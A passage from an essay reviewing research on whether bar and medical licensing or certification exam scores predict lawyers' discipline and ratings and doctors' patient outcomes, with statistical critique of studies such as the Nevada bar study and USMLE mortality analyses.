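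The table gives their results for three methods. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the job. The last column shows the 2022 estimate as the chance that, of two applicants, the one who scores higher also does the job better.

| Method | Observed correlation | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
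|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.28 and 0.36 (two analyses) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work samples | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |

Job knowledge tests are the tests most similar to licensing exams. In 59 studies of tests written for the job in question, the observed correlation with job performance was 0.31. It fell to 0.22 when analysts included tests that had little to do with the job. A licensing exam probably falls between the two, because it covers a whole profession, and a lawyer who practises only family law makes little use of what she learned about torts.

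The estimates behind these averages also vary widely. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66. Most of the figures rest on supervisors' ratings, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that researchers know little about what those ratings measure.

The new estimates are lower mainly because Sackett and his co-authors removed most of the corrections for range restriction. Earlier analysts usually calculated *U* from the few studies in which employers had used the test to choose staff, then applied it to every study they had collected. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen by other means. Those people's scores had usually lost little of their spread, so this correction was too large. In the pooled research on work samples, 53 of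 the 54 studies tested existing staff. Where nobody knew the right correction, Sackett and his co-authors preferred to make none and accept a slight underestimate.

Other psychologists objected that not knowing the amount of restriction is no reason to treat it as zero. Ones and Viswesvaran argued that studies of applicants and studies of existing staff find similar correlations for cognitive ability tests, so both must be affected by similar restriction. Sackett and colleagues replied that the important difference is whether employers had used the test to choose the people studied. They cited a 1984 analysis of cognitive ability tests in which the observed correlations were 0.34 and 0.30 where employers had not used the test, and 0.26 where they had. They also support correcting for restriction when the necessary information exists.

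Everyone in practice has passed the licensing exam, so restriction is likely to be substantial. Examiners, unlike most employers, have the scores of the people they rejected, so they can calculate *U* for the people in a study instead of guessing it from the pass rate. Such guesses can be badly wrong. At 174 American colleges, an average of 62% of applicants received offers. If colleges had chosen students on SAT scores alone, *U* would have been 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2 because they also considered other things. A state does not weigh other qualities against a bar exam score in that way, but some people who pass never practise and others pass only after several attempts, so a guess from the pass rate may also be wrong for the lawyers in a study. If *U* were 1.2 in the invented study, the corrected correlation would be 0.25 instead of 0.31.

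## The bar exam and how lawyers perform

Researchers have compared bar exam results with ratings of lawyers by people who know their work and with records of later state discipline. The ratings come mainly from one study in Nevada and have almost no link with exam scores. Discipline has a clearer link with scores, but lawyers with low scores may end up in different jobs from lawyers with high scores, and that could explain much of the link.

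### The Nevada study

The study grew out of a disagreement between David Faigman, dean of the law school now called UC Law San Francisco, and Richard Trachok, a longtime member of Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners. In March 2017 Faigman argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that California's pass mark was needlessly high, and Trachok told him he thought the exam was a valid test of competence. According to UC Law SF, Faigman asked whether California's lawyers were better than New York's just because their pass mark was higher, and neither man had data to answer the question. But Trachok had access to Nevada's exam results. The Nevada Supreme Court approved the study, and AccessLex, a non-profit that supports research on legal education, paid for it.

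*Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) combined Nevada's bar results with surveys of new lawyers and of the supervisors, peers and judges who rated them. UC Law SF (2021) invited people who had passed the Nevada exam between January 2014 and February 2020, offering a $10 gift card and three continuing education credits for a 15-minute survey. Of 1,414 lawyers, 524 (37%) took part. Participants named their own raters and also rated themselves.

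The questions drew on Shultz and Zedeck's 26 factors in lawyers' effectiveness. Kwon, Trachok and Faigman, in *The Nevada Bar Exam Study*, list five abilities that the raters judged:

- reasoning through a problem to a conclusion
- understanding legal concepts and using legal sources
- identifying the relevant facts and issues in a case
- producing well-organised work
- writing clearly and persuasively

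A bar exam is meant to test much the same abilities that the supervisors rated, so a weak link between scores and ratings is harder to excuse than it would be if they had rated lawyers on tact or honesty.

Kwon and colleagues still found a weak link between ratings and exam scores. They describe the relationship with multiple-choice scores as "negligible, although positive", and report the same for the essays and the performance test. The performance test result is more surprising, because its tasks look most like a new lawyer's work.

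Judges were the exception, giving somewhat better ratings to lawyers with higher essay scores. Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), an earlier account by Faigman and Trachok, also reports this modest link for the performance test. Judges may be the best raters in the study, since they read a lawyer's filings next to an opponent's and have no stake in her career. However, four groups of raters and three parts of the exam make twelve comparisons. If the exam had no link with any of the ratings and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The judges' ratings are a good reason for a larger study of judges, but so far they are only weak evidence of a link.

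### How much the ratings can show

Two features of the study could make a real link between exam scores and ratings look smaller. Participants chose which supervisors rated them. If most left out supervisors who had criticised their work, as seems likely, most ratings would be favourable and would differ too little for exam scores to predict much. Lawyers who expected poor ratings may also have been among the 63% who did not take part. Neither problem obviously favours low scorers over high scorers, so they are more likely to have hidden a link than to have reversed one.

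The delay between the exam and the ratings may also have weakened the link between them. The raters answered in autumn 2021, when some participants had held a licence for more than seven years. A licensing exam is meant to protect a new lawyer's first clients, and someone who began with a weak grasp of contract law could have learned it or stopped taking contract cases by then. All the participants had also passed the exam, and this restricted range of scores tends to lower the correlation.

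Defenders of an exam can always blame a poor result on measurement, so the size of these effects matters. Suppose that "negligible" meant an observed correlation of 0.05. With 524 lawyers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.14. The corrections used earlier for the invented study, with a reliability of 0.5 and a *U* of 1.5, would raise 0.05 to 0.11 and the top of the interval to 0.28. At 0.11, the higher scorer of two candidates would be the better lawyer 53% of the time, and at 0.28 about 59%. The real interval would be wider, because some of the people participants named will not have replied.

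So the Nevada data are consistent with the bar exam being a modest predictor of how well lawyers do their work, but hard to reconcile with it being a strong one. The job knowledge tests that employers use had an uncorrected correlation of 0.31 with job performance, and a study of this size would very probably have detected a correlation that large.

Some participants had failed the exam before they passed, which gives some evidence about people below the pass mark. UC Law SF reports that nearly half of those who failed at the first attempt performed as well as or better than those who passed. If the comparison is with the average first-time passer, this fits a weak link between the exam and the ratings or none, because about half would match or beat that average if the two were unrelated. The group also leaves out everyone who failed and never passed, and those who passed later had usually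 studied the law again before doing so.

Faigman and Trachok go too far in concluding that the data did not support the basic assumption linking exam scores with minimum competence. They tested whether higher scores go with better ratings among people who had all eventually passed, and Kane's defence of licensing exams does not require such a link. Kwon and colleagues themselves think there is probably some score below which nobody should get a licence. Their evidence is more relevant to where states set the passing score. Out of 200 on the multiple-choice scale, New York requires 133, Nevada required 138 at the time, and California required 144 until it moved to 139 in 2020. The Nevada evidence gives very little support to the claim that a higher passing score produces better lawyers.

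Trachok, a defender of the exam, says that without the study he would not have agreed to drop the national multiple-choice section. Nevada has since decided to drop it.

Bar examiners usually answer research like this with Susan Case's argument, made in The Bar Examiner, that the exam is not meant to predict later work. When a New York State Bar Association task force criticised the Uniform Bar Exam, NCBE (2023) attributed many of the criticisms to errors and wrong assumptions about the statistics of testing. Range restriction and the lawyers' choice of their own raters would be fair objections of that kind to the Nevada study. Case's argument is a weaker reply to it. If the exam measures legal reasoning and writing, and those abilities last longer than a few months, then supervisors' ratings of a lawyer's reasoning and writing a few years later should be at least somewhat related to exam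 scores.

An older experiment avoided most of the problems with raters. For *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, Klein (1983) had 485 bar applicants take both the bar exam and a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. Everyone did the same tasks, and the group was not limited to people who already held a licence. Klein concluded that the two tests measured "similar but not identical skills", which is a more favourable result for the exam than the Nevada ratings. But the applicants knew they were being watched, so the result reflects the best they could do over two days more than how they would ordinarily work.

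### Lawyers who face discipline

Jeffrey Kinsler, a law professor at Belmont University, compared state disciplinary records with the number of exam attempts for Tennessee lawyers who took the bar exam between 2005 and 2014. Among lawyers who took the exam once, 8.64 per 1,000 faced discipline, compared with 15.77 among those who took it twice and 26.32 among those who took it four or more times (*Failed The Bar Exam?*, Above the Law, 2018).

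Kinsler expected this because he thought failing the exam and getting into trouble as a lawyer had the same causes. In his view, people fail the exam through poor study habits or weak academic skills, and lawyers get into trouble mainly through lack of diligence and incompetence. He also found a stronger link for discipline over client neglect or incompetence than for discipline in general. That partly answers Kane's objection that disciplinary records depend more on character than on the competence an exam measures.

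Discipline was rare even among lawyers who retook the exam, though, so the highest rate may be based on very few people. If 200 lawyers had needed four or more attempts, that rate would mean about five were disciplined, and two more or two fewer cases would change it a lot. The records also cover only these lawyers' early careers.

In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected public records for 240,707 lawyers admitted in California from 1975 to 2016. Of these lawyers, 2.7% had been publicly disciplined. Almost none of the discipline came in a lawyer's first ten years. After that, the share of lawyers who had been disciplined rose steadily, to about 5% 35 years after admission.

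What they lacked was exam scores. They estimated each lawyer's score from his or her law school, using the school's typical LSAT results and the known relationship between the LSAT and the bar exam. When California released real averages for 2016, the estimates were close: 1605 against an actual 1620 for Stanford, and 1570 against 1562 for the University of Southern California. They then fitted a model to 104,992 lawyers:

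*z* = 15.98 − 0.138*s* − 0.186*t* + 0.0016*st*

probability of discipline = *e*<sup>*z*</sup> ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>)

Here *s* is the estimated score on the 200-point scale and *t* is years since admission. After 35 years, *z* is −2.34 and the probability is 8.8% for a lawyer at California's old pass mark of 144. At New York's pass mark of 133, *z* is −1.44 and the probability is 19%. For an average first-time passer, who scores about 155, the probability is 3.7%.

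If the pass mark were lowered, the 19% figure would apply only to people who scored right at the new mark. Everyone else the change let in would have scored higher, and many of them would have become lawyers anyway, because most people who keep retaking the exam eventually pass.

A more basic problem is that the model gives every graduate of a school the same score, so a strong student at a weak school counts as a low scorer. Strictly, the model shows that graduates of schools with low average scores face more discipline, which is a finding about schools as much as about the exam.

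Anderson and Muller also checked the result without using the LSAT. Most people who pass California's July exam join the bar in December, and most who pass the February exam join in June. Most July candidates are taking the exam for the first time, while repeaters are more common in February. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had a record of discipline, against 9.1% of the June group. The researchers wrote one equation for each group, using the 2018 shares of first-time and repeat candidates, and solved for the discipline rate of each type of candidate. The answers imply that repeaters made up about 10% of the December group and 60% of the June group. Applying 2018 shares to people who took the exam around 1980 is rough, but the gap in discipline between the December and June groups doesn't depend on it.

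| Lawyers | Public discipline per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tennessee, one attempt | 9 |
| Tennessee, two attempts | 16 |
| Tennessee, four or more attempts | 26 |
| California, first-time passers, after 35 years | 38 |
| California, repeaters, after 35 years | 126 |

In both states, people who struggled with the exam faced discipline about three times as often as people who passed on their first try. Exam results are still a poor way to predict which individuals will be disciplined. If California had turned away everyone who had to repeat the exam, it would have kept out about seven lawyers with no public discipline in 35 years for each one it later disciplined. Some lawyers with clean records will have committed misconduct that nobody caught, since a clean record only means that the state took no public action.

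### What the disciplinary link means

William Wesley Patton, an emeritus professor at Whittier Law School, pointed out in *144 is not the answer* (2017) that Anderson and Muller had conceded they did not prove that low scores cause misconduct. In *A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies* (2019), he argued that the data do not support the drastic remedies proposed. This is a fair criticism of Kinsler, who wanted every state to limit candidates to three attempts, but it is less fair to Anderson and Muller, who took no position on where California should set its pass mark and asked the state to repeat the analysis with real scores.

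Lawyers' discipline rates may plausibly differ for reasons unrelated to legal ability. Graduates of elite schools often join large firms, where new lawyers may never handle clients' money. A lawyer who works alone handles fees, deposits and the trust account herself, and may be tempted to borrow from the account when money is short. Anderson and Muller cite a California report in which sole practitioners accounted for two-thirds of a year's complaints and 78% of completed disciplinary prosecutions. Well-connected lawyers may also be better at defending themselves against an allegation.

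Anderson and Muller reply that why low scorers face more discipline doesn't matter to a state choosing a pass mark, because a lower mark would still let in more people who are later disciplined. That forecast holds if the newcomers take the same kinds of jobs as earlier low scorers, but it isn't evidence that the exam measures competence. If solo practice leads to the complaints, a state could protect clients better by auditing trust accounts than by making the exam harder.

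Anderson and Muller cite a 2013 study of Connecticut lawyers as support, but it helps their case less than they suggest. Failing the bar exam predicted discipline even after the researchers controlled for applicants' character records. Once they also controlled for law school rank and grades, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Anderson and Muller attribute this to the close correlation between grades and exam scores, and they are probably right. But it also means that, in Connecticut, knowing whether someone had failed the exam added little to what her law school record already showed.

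Comparing whole states gives a different result. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) used discipline figures from up to 48 jurisdictions for 2013 to 2018 and found no relationship between a state's pass mark and its numbers of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions. Anderson and Muller rightly distrust such comparisons because states differ so much in how they investigate and punish lawyers. A strict bar authority might set a high pass mark and also pursue more complaints, which would hide any benefit of the mark.

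Changes within a state are more informative. In the 1980s, four states ended diploma privilege, which had admitted graduates of their own law schools without an exam. During their first ten years of practice, lawyers admitted this way were publicly sanctioned about as often as those who had passed the exam. After that they were sanctioned slightly more often, and the gap was larger but still modest after twenty years. Wisconsin still has diploma privilege, and lawyers who used it are publicly disciplined at the same rate as those there who passed a bar exam.

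This is the best evidence on the effect of requiring the exam, and it suggests a small benefit that appears late. The exam could still identify risky people. Most graduates of accredited schools eventually pass, so removing the exam adds only a few lawyers who never would have, and an average across all lawyers could hide a much higher rate among those few.

### Experienced lawyers and the exam

California often makes disciplined lawyers retake the bar exam before they can practise again. From 2011 to 2018 they passed on 37 of 360 attempts, or 10.3%, although all of them had passed before. Anderson and Muller treat this as more evidence of a link between low scores and misconduct.

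Disciplined lawyers' scores need to be compared with those of experienced lawyers who have not been disciplined. In a small study by Steven Foster, of Oklahoma City University School of Law, 16 such lawyers took a simulated multiple-choice section of the bar exam, and none reached a passing score. Disciplined lawyers may therefore do badly on the exam mainly because they left law school long ago.

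The main weakness of Foster's test is that the lawyers took the exam without the weeks of study that candidates normally do. Practising lawyers are not used to recalling from memory rules that they can look up at work. Their failure supports Merritt and her colleagues' complaint about memorisation, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was useless when they were new, just as a good surgeon might fail a first-year chemistry paper. The small sample matters less. If the 16 lawyers had been a random sample, zero passes would put the true pass rate for such lawyers below about 17%. Foster would have learned more by testing lawyers with strong and weak reputations, or by letting half of them use reference books.

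The result does raise the question of whose performance should set the standard. Foster and Gutowski (2026) say one problem with the scoring of the NextGen exam is that it uses recent graduates' performance as the baseline. Recent graduates are the most likely to have the rules fresh in memory, so a passing mark based on their performance could demand more recall than lawyers use in practice.

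## Medical exams and what happens to patients

Doctors' results are easier to measure than lawyers' because hospitals record whether a patient died or had to come back. Researchers have matched those records with the exam scores of thousands of doctors and found that patients of high scorers die slightly less often than patients of low scorers. These studies are the strongest evidence that exam scores are related to job performance, although employees of the exam makers carried out many of them.

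The studies cover licensing exams, mainly the USMLE, and the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam. Doctors take the certification exam after residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, and have normally passed the licensing exam by then. A link between certification scores and patients' deaths is therefore evidence about differences among doctors whom the states already consider fit to practise.

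### Certification scores and deaths in hospital

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 new hospitalists (doctors who treat hospital patients) who finished their training between 2016 and 2018. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The patients' median age was 79.

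The researchers divided the doctors into quarters by exam score and compared the patients of the top and bottom quarters, adjusting for the patients' characteristics, the doctors' years of experience and the year. They also compared doctors only with others in the same hospital.

| Outcome | Average for all patients | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
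| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower | 0.28 |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower | 0.52 |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower | 0.31 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | no significant difference | – |

A difference of 0.28 percentage points is about one fewer death per 360 stays. The 95% confidence interval around the 8% runs from 3.1% to 13.0%, or from about one fewer death per 920 stays to one per 220. The gap in deaths was about as large after 30 days as after seven, so deaths among high scorers' patients were probably not just delayed by a week or two, though the 30-day confidence interval only narrowly excludes zero.

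This difference is too small to see in one doctor's record. The average doctor in the study had 66 of these stays, with two to three deaths expected within a week. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top would change that number by about 0.2. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 68,000 stays in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Nevada study, which had 524 participants, could easily have missed a link of similar strength among lawyers.

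If the scores reflect a real difference in care, and patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter had died at the same rate as patients of doctors in the top quarter, about 320 fewer patients would have died within a week of admission.

High scorers also consulted specialists 2.4% more often, or about one extra consultation in 40 stays. The exam may partly measure whether doctors know when to ask for help, but the difference is small.

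In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), ABIM said that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. That is too strong, because nobody assigned patients to doctors at random. But the study has an advantage over studies of licensing exams, because its bottom quarter of scorers probably includes some doctors who failed and went on treating patients without a certificate. ABIM describes the quarters as covering everyone who took the exam.

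### An open-book test and the choices doctors make

Certified internists used to take a long exam every ten years to keep their certificates. Since 2022 they have been able to choose the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment instead, which has up to 30 open-book questions every quarter and a pass or fail decision after five years.

ABIM (2025) reported a study of this test, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2025, that covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and more than 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors with scores in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Their readmissions within seven days were 5% lower. The mortality figures imply that about 5% of the patients died within a week, compared with 3.5% in the earlier study. The rate was probably higher because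 many of the stays fell during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The hospital stays came from the two years before each doctor started the test, so the test can't have improved the care during those stays. The result shows only that doctors who scored well already had fewer patient deaths. A common complaint in law is that licensing exams reward memorising. This test was open-book, and higher scores still went with better patient survival, so it measured at least partly the ability to find and apply knowledge.

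Researchers have also looked at decisions made mostly by one doctor, such as whether to order a test, which are easier to attribute to that doctor than a patient's death is. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) covered 7,089 general internists and 898,365 Medicare patients. It tracked 25 services that usually do patients little good, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men of 75 or older. Among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the assessment, 28.6% received at least one of these services, compared with 31.0% in the bottom quarter, a difference of about one patient in 40.

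*Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review of older research, describes a 2008 study of the ten-year exam. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 17% more likely to receive all three recommended checks for diabetes. But even doctors who scored above 600 met all three standards only 40% of the time.

### The licensing exam

The main evidence on the USMLE comes from Pennsylvania, where Norcini and colleagues linked doctors' exam scores to 196,881 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. The patients had one of five conditions: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study covered more than 1,750 doctors, all family physicians or general internists, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023). The researchers averaged each doctor's scores across the three Steps. An average one standard deviation higher was associated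 with 5.51% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They kept one stay per patient, leaving 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They estimated a 6% reduction in the odds of death, with a confidence interval from 1% to 11%. Since 2.7% of the patients died, this is a reduction of about 0.16 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 640 patients.

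The Pennsylvania estimate looks smaller than the certification result only because it covers a smaller gap in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. Over that gap, the Pennsylvania estimate implies roughly 14% fewer deaths, or four fewer per 1,000 patients. The uncertainty is wide, from about 3% to 26%, so the two exams may well be equally strongly linked to patient deaths.

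Abulela and colleagues attributed about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying to the doctor and 12% to the hospital. In their model, doctors' effects on the log odds of death have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and a difference of one standard deviation in exam score goes with a change of 0.06. From these figures, a rough calculation (dividing 0.06 by 0.45) gives a correlation of about 0.14, so exam scores account for around 2% of the differences between doctors. Of two licensed doctors, the higher scorer would have the lower death rate about 54% of the time.

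The true correlation may be higher. Hospital records don't fully capture how ill patients were, so some of the apparent differences between doctors will reflect their patients' health, which weakens the measured correlation. Abulela and colleagues also point out that everyone in the data had passed all three Steps, so the lowest scorers were missing.

Some evidence also covers doctors who failed a Step before passing it. Lombardi et al. (2023) reviewed 92 studies of the USMLE and performance in residency, including one on emergency medicine trainees. Of the trainees who had failed Step 1 in medical school, 46.2% later received a formal reprimand or warning, needed extra time, or didn't finish, compared with 17.5% of the others. That gap is much larger than any in the studies of scores among doctors who passed, and it fits Kane's view that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. However,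 it comes from a single study of trainees, and a reprimand doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed.

An earlier study, published by Norcini and others in 2014, looked only at doctors who had trained abroad. Those with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients a decade later. Licensing boards are particularly interested in this group because they know less about foreign medical schools than about American ones, and so have more need of a common exam. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a British study that links low scores on postgraduate exams with later sanctions, notes that Norcini and his co-authors never discussed causes directly but implied that the knowledge tested kept patients alive. Norcini and his co-authors did acknowledge that nobody can randomly assign people to pass or fail.

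### Carmody's objections

Bryan Carmody, a paediatrician who writes about medical education, criticised the Pennsylvania study in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*. Carmody wrote in April 2024, before the research on certification scores came out, so the criticism concerns the licensing exam, though much of it also applies to the certification research.

Carmody first points out that the study's researchers were affiliated with the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which runs the USMLE with the state boards' federation, and that exam fees paid for the study. The concern is that researchers make many reasonable choices in an analysis and may lean towards the ones that suit them. Carmody does not accuse the NBME researchers of misconduct. In one experiment, 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their estimates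 ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

Outsiders cannot check the choices because only the exam's owners hold every doctor's scores. The 2025 analysis does not solve this problem. Four people working within the NBME wrote it, two of whom had also written the original paper, and the data remain closed.

Some of the study's choices need explaining. Norcini and his co-authors studied deaths in hospital but left out doctors who called themselves hospitalists and patients who moved between hospitals. Unlike large hospitals, small ones can send their sickest patients elsewhere, so leaving out transferred patients may have distorted the comparison.

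Carmody's main objection is that a team treats each patient, but the study credited the result to one doctor. A patient with a heart attack may see an emergency doctor, a cardiologist, a radiologist, intensive care staff and whoever is on call that night. Carmody argues that nothing else in the analysis matters if researchers can't attribute the outcome to a doctor. This objection has some support from the finding that hospitals account for more than twice as much of the variation as doctors do.

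The effects are also small. The paper compared the effect on deaths with that of low-dose aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Carmody was less impressed and put the difference in deaths at about 0.2% for two-thirds of doctors. An exam score one standard deviation higher shortened a hospital stay by less than two hours.

Other traits had larger effects than the exam. In the same model, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of dying, and patients of board-certified doctors stayed slightly longer in hospital. Carmody takes these results as a sign that the model failed to adjust for differences between patients or places. A larger effect for another trait doesn't disprove the exam's effect, but the longer stays of certified doctors' patients make it harder to treat shorter stays as a sign of better care.

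Finally, high scorers get better opportunities. Residency programmes choose trainees partly by USMLE score. Lombardi et al. cite a finding that 94% of programmes considered Step 1 important in deciding whom to interview, and 68% required a minimum score. A slightly higher score can lead to a better residency and then to a better hospital, and either could explain why fewer of a high scorer's patients die. Carmody suspects that medical school prestige, college chemistry grades or the income of the area where a doctor was born would predict patient deaths about as well as USMLE scores do.

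### Comparing doctors within one hospital

The certification studies use hospital fixed effects, which give each hospital its own baseline death rate, so a doctor's patients are compared only with those of other doctors at the same hospital. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that the researchers did the same for the open-book test.

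Comparing doctors within the same hospital deals with the worry that high scorers get jobs at better hospitals. It removes any advantage that all of a hospital's doctors share, such as more nurses, newer equipment or richer patients. It also removes most of the problem of small hospitals transferring their sickest patients. The 2025 analysis of the licensing exam also gave each hospital its own baseline, but its method assumes that the baselines are unrelated to doctors' scores. If high scorers gather in good hospitals, the estimated link between scores and patient outcomes could include some of the hospitals' advantage.

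Fixed effects do not remove differences in training, since a doctor from a strong residency brings that training to any hospital. How much this matters depends on the exam. Doctors take the certification exam after residency, so if a good residency produces both high scores and better care, the scores correctly reflect the doctors' training. But they take the first two Steps of the licensing exam before residency, and those scores help decide who gets the best places, so a high score may predict better care partly because it helped the doctor get better training.

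Since January 2022, Step 1 results have been reported only as pass or fail, so residency programmes no longer see the scores. The NBME could eventually check whether the unreported scores still predict patients' deaths. If they did, the reason could not be that programmes used Step 1 scores to choose residents, though programmes still see Step 2 scores, which would complicate the test.

Doctors in the same hospital also treat different kinds of patients. Hospitalists mostly treat whoever arrives on their shift, so their patients are assigned more nearly at random than those of family doctors, who treat their own patients in hospital. This is a good reason to trust the certification studies more than the Pennsylvania study, which excluded hospitalists. Some hospitals may still send difficult cases to the doctors they trust most, which would make high scorers look worse than they are.

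The objection about teams is somewhat weaker when comparing doctors within a hospital, because they share nurses, specialists and radiologists. When several doctors treat a patient and researchers attribute the outcome to one of them, good and bad doctors usually look more alike than they are. This makes a real link look weaker and seldom creates a false one. Carmody is right that nobody should judge an individual doctor this way, but an average over hundreds of thousands of stays can still show a link even when many outcomes are attributed imprecisely.

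Statistical methods can't resolve the objections about who owns the exams. ABIM employs the lead researcher on the certification studies, and it has as much interest in the value of its certificate as the NBME has in the USMLE. The 2024 study had co-authors at Harvard Medical School, and the open-book test gave much the same result, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of the analysis. A study by an independent team with access to the scores would be more convincing.

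Whether an effect is too small to matter depends on the decision. An effect of one death in 360 stays could justify keeping an exam for a board that licenses or certifies thousands of doctors, but it would be a poor reason for a patient to choose a doctor by exam score, even if scores were public. Licensing depends on whether people pass, however, and none of these studies shows how many deaths a given pass mark prevents. Wenghofer and Boulet, whose review of Canadian research is discussed below, acknowledge that comparisons of countries with and without medical licensing exams have found few differences in patients' outcomes.

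### What an observed exam adds

Canada used to have two licensing exams for doctors. One was a computer-based test of knowledge and clinical decisions. In the other, candidates moved through stations where they took histories, examined patients and discussed treatment, while doctors scored them with checklists and rating scales. Because there were two exams, researchers could study how well each predicted different parts of the job.

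The best-known study, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, followed 3,424 doctors who took the observed exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. It compared their scores with later complaints to the medical regulators. According to Patient Care's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*, doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 1.17 more complaints a year per 100 doctors, a rate 38% higher, counting only complaints that the regulators did not dismiss. Over a 35-year career, the difference would come to about 0.4 complaints per doctor.

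The written exam predicted less about complaints. According to Wellbery's summary in *Tips from Other Journals*, multiple-choice scores were associated with the total number of complaints but not with complaints about communication or quality of care. Neither exam predicted complaints about professionalism.

These doctors' scores also varied more than might be expected in a licensed group. The Medical Council of Canada's *Score Association MCCQE Part II Clinical Practice Performance 2009* (2009) reports that they spanned about four standard deviations on the written exam and seven on the observed one. Range restriction was therefore probably less of a problem for the observed exam, which may help explain why it predicted complaints as well as it did.

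*Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice* (Wenghofer and Boulet, 2022) reviews this work and the studies that followed it. In every study but one, doctors with better exam results did better on at least one measure of their work, such as treating asthma and high blood pressure or avoiding unsuitable prescriptions. The exception was a study of antibiotics for viral infections. Some of these links showed no sign of weakening seven to ten years after the exam.

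Wenghofer and Boulet mainly emphasize which scores predicted which results. For example, women were more likely to have a mammogram if their doctor had scored well on communication in the observed exam, but the doctor's overall score on either exam made no difference. This makes sense, since persuading a patient to be screened takes conversation more than knowledge. If high scorers were simply luckier or better connected, there is no obvious reason why their communication scores would predict screening when their overall scores did not. The Canadian studies are therefore a partial answer to Carmody in the case of a licensing exam.

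The pattern is less tidy than the review makes it seem. With several scores and many outcomes, reviewers can often find a sensible reason for whichever links turn up. A 2020 study of doctors in Alberta found that complaints were associated with results on the written exam but not the observed one. Wenghofer and Boulet attribute this to the study's counting complaints of every kind, but the opposite result would have needed less explanation. Neither was an outsider, since Wenghofer had co-written the complaints study and Boulet had been the Medical Council of Canada's interim director of assessment.

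They also say that the research cannot show whether people who pass are safe to practise, partly because none of the outcomes has a threshold separating safe from unsafe care.

Canada no longer gives the observed exam, in which an examiner watched the candidate with a patient. The USMLE programme suspended its equivalent, Step 2 Clinical Skills, during the pandemic and cancelled it in January 2021. Both countries still give the written tests. Wenghofer and Boulet warn that dropping the observed exam may lead to more complaints, and suggest comparing doctors who took it with those who did not.

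### What supervisors' ratings predict

Supervisors in American residency programmes watch new doctors at work for years and give them Milestone ratings, which cover knowledge, patient care, communication, professionalism and other abilities. Gray and colleagues tested the final ratings of the same 6,898 hospitalists and found no link with any patient outcome. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than those of low-rated doctors, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. The interval includes a small reduction in the risk of death but excludes one of 8%.

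The rating for medical knowledge showed no link either, although it covers much the same ability as the exam. Supervisors may see little point in recording fine distinctions once they have decided that a trainee is ready to graduate, and some programmes may rate more generously than others. Gray argued that a good standardised exam can give more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgments.

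The evidence on hospital deaths supports Gray, but other outcomes give a different result. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (2025) compared ratings of doctors' professionalism and communication with patient surveys from their first year of working alone. Doctors with better ratings got better answers to every question about their behaviour and communication. In surgery the findings conflict. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (2024) links surgeons' ratings in training to their patients' early outcomes, and recommends that programmes use the ratings to find trainees who need help before they graduate. But another study, of general surgeons, found no link between the ratings and complications.

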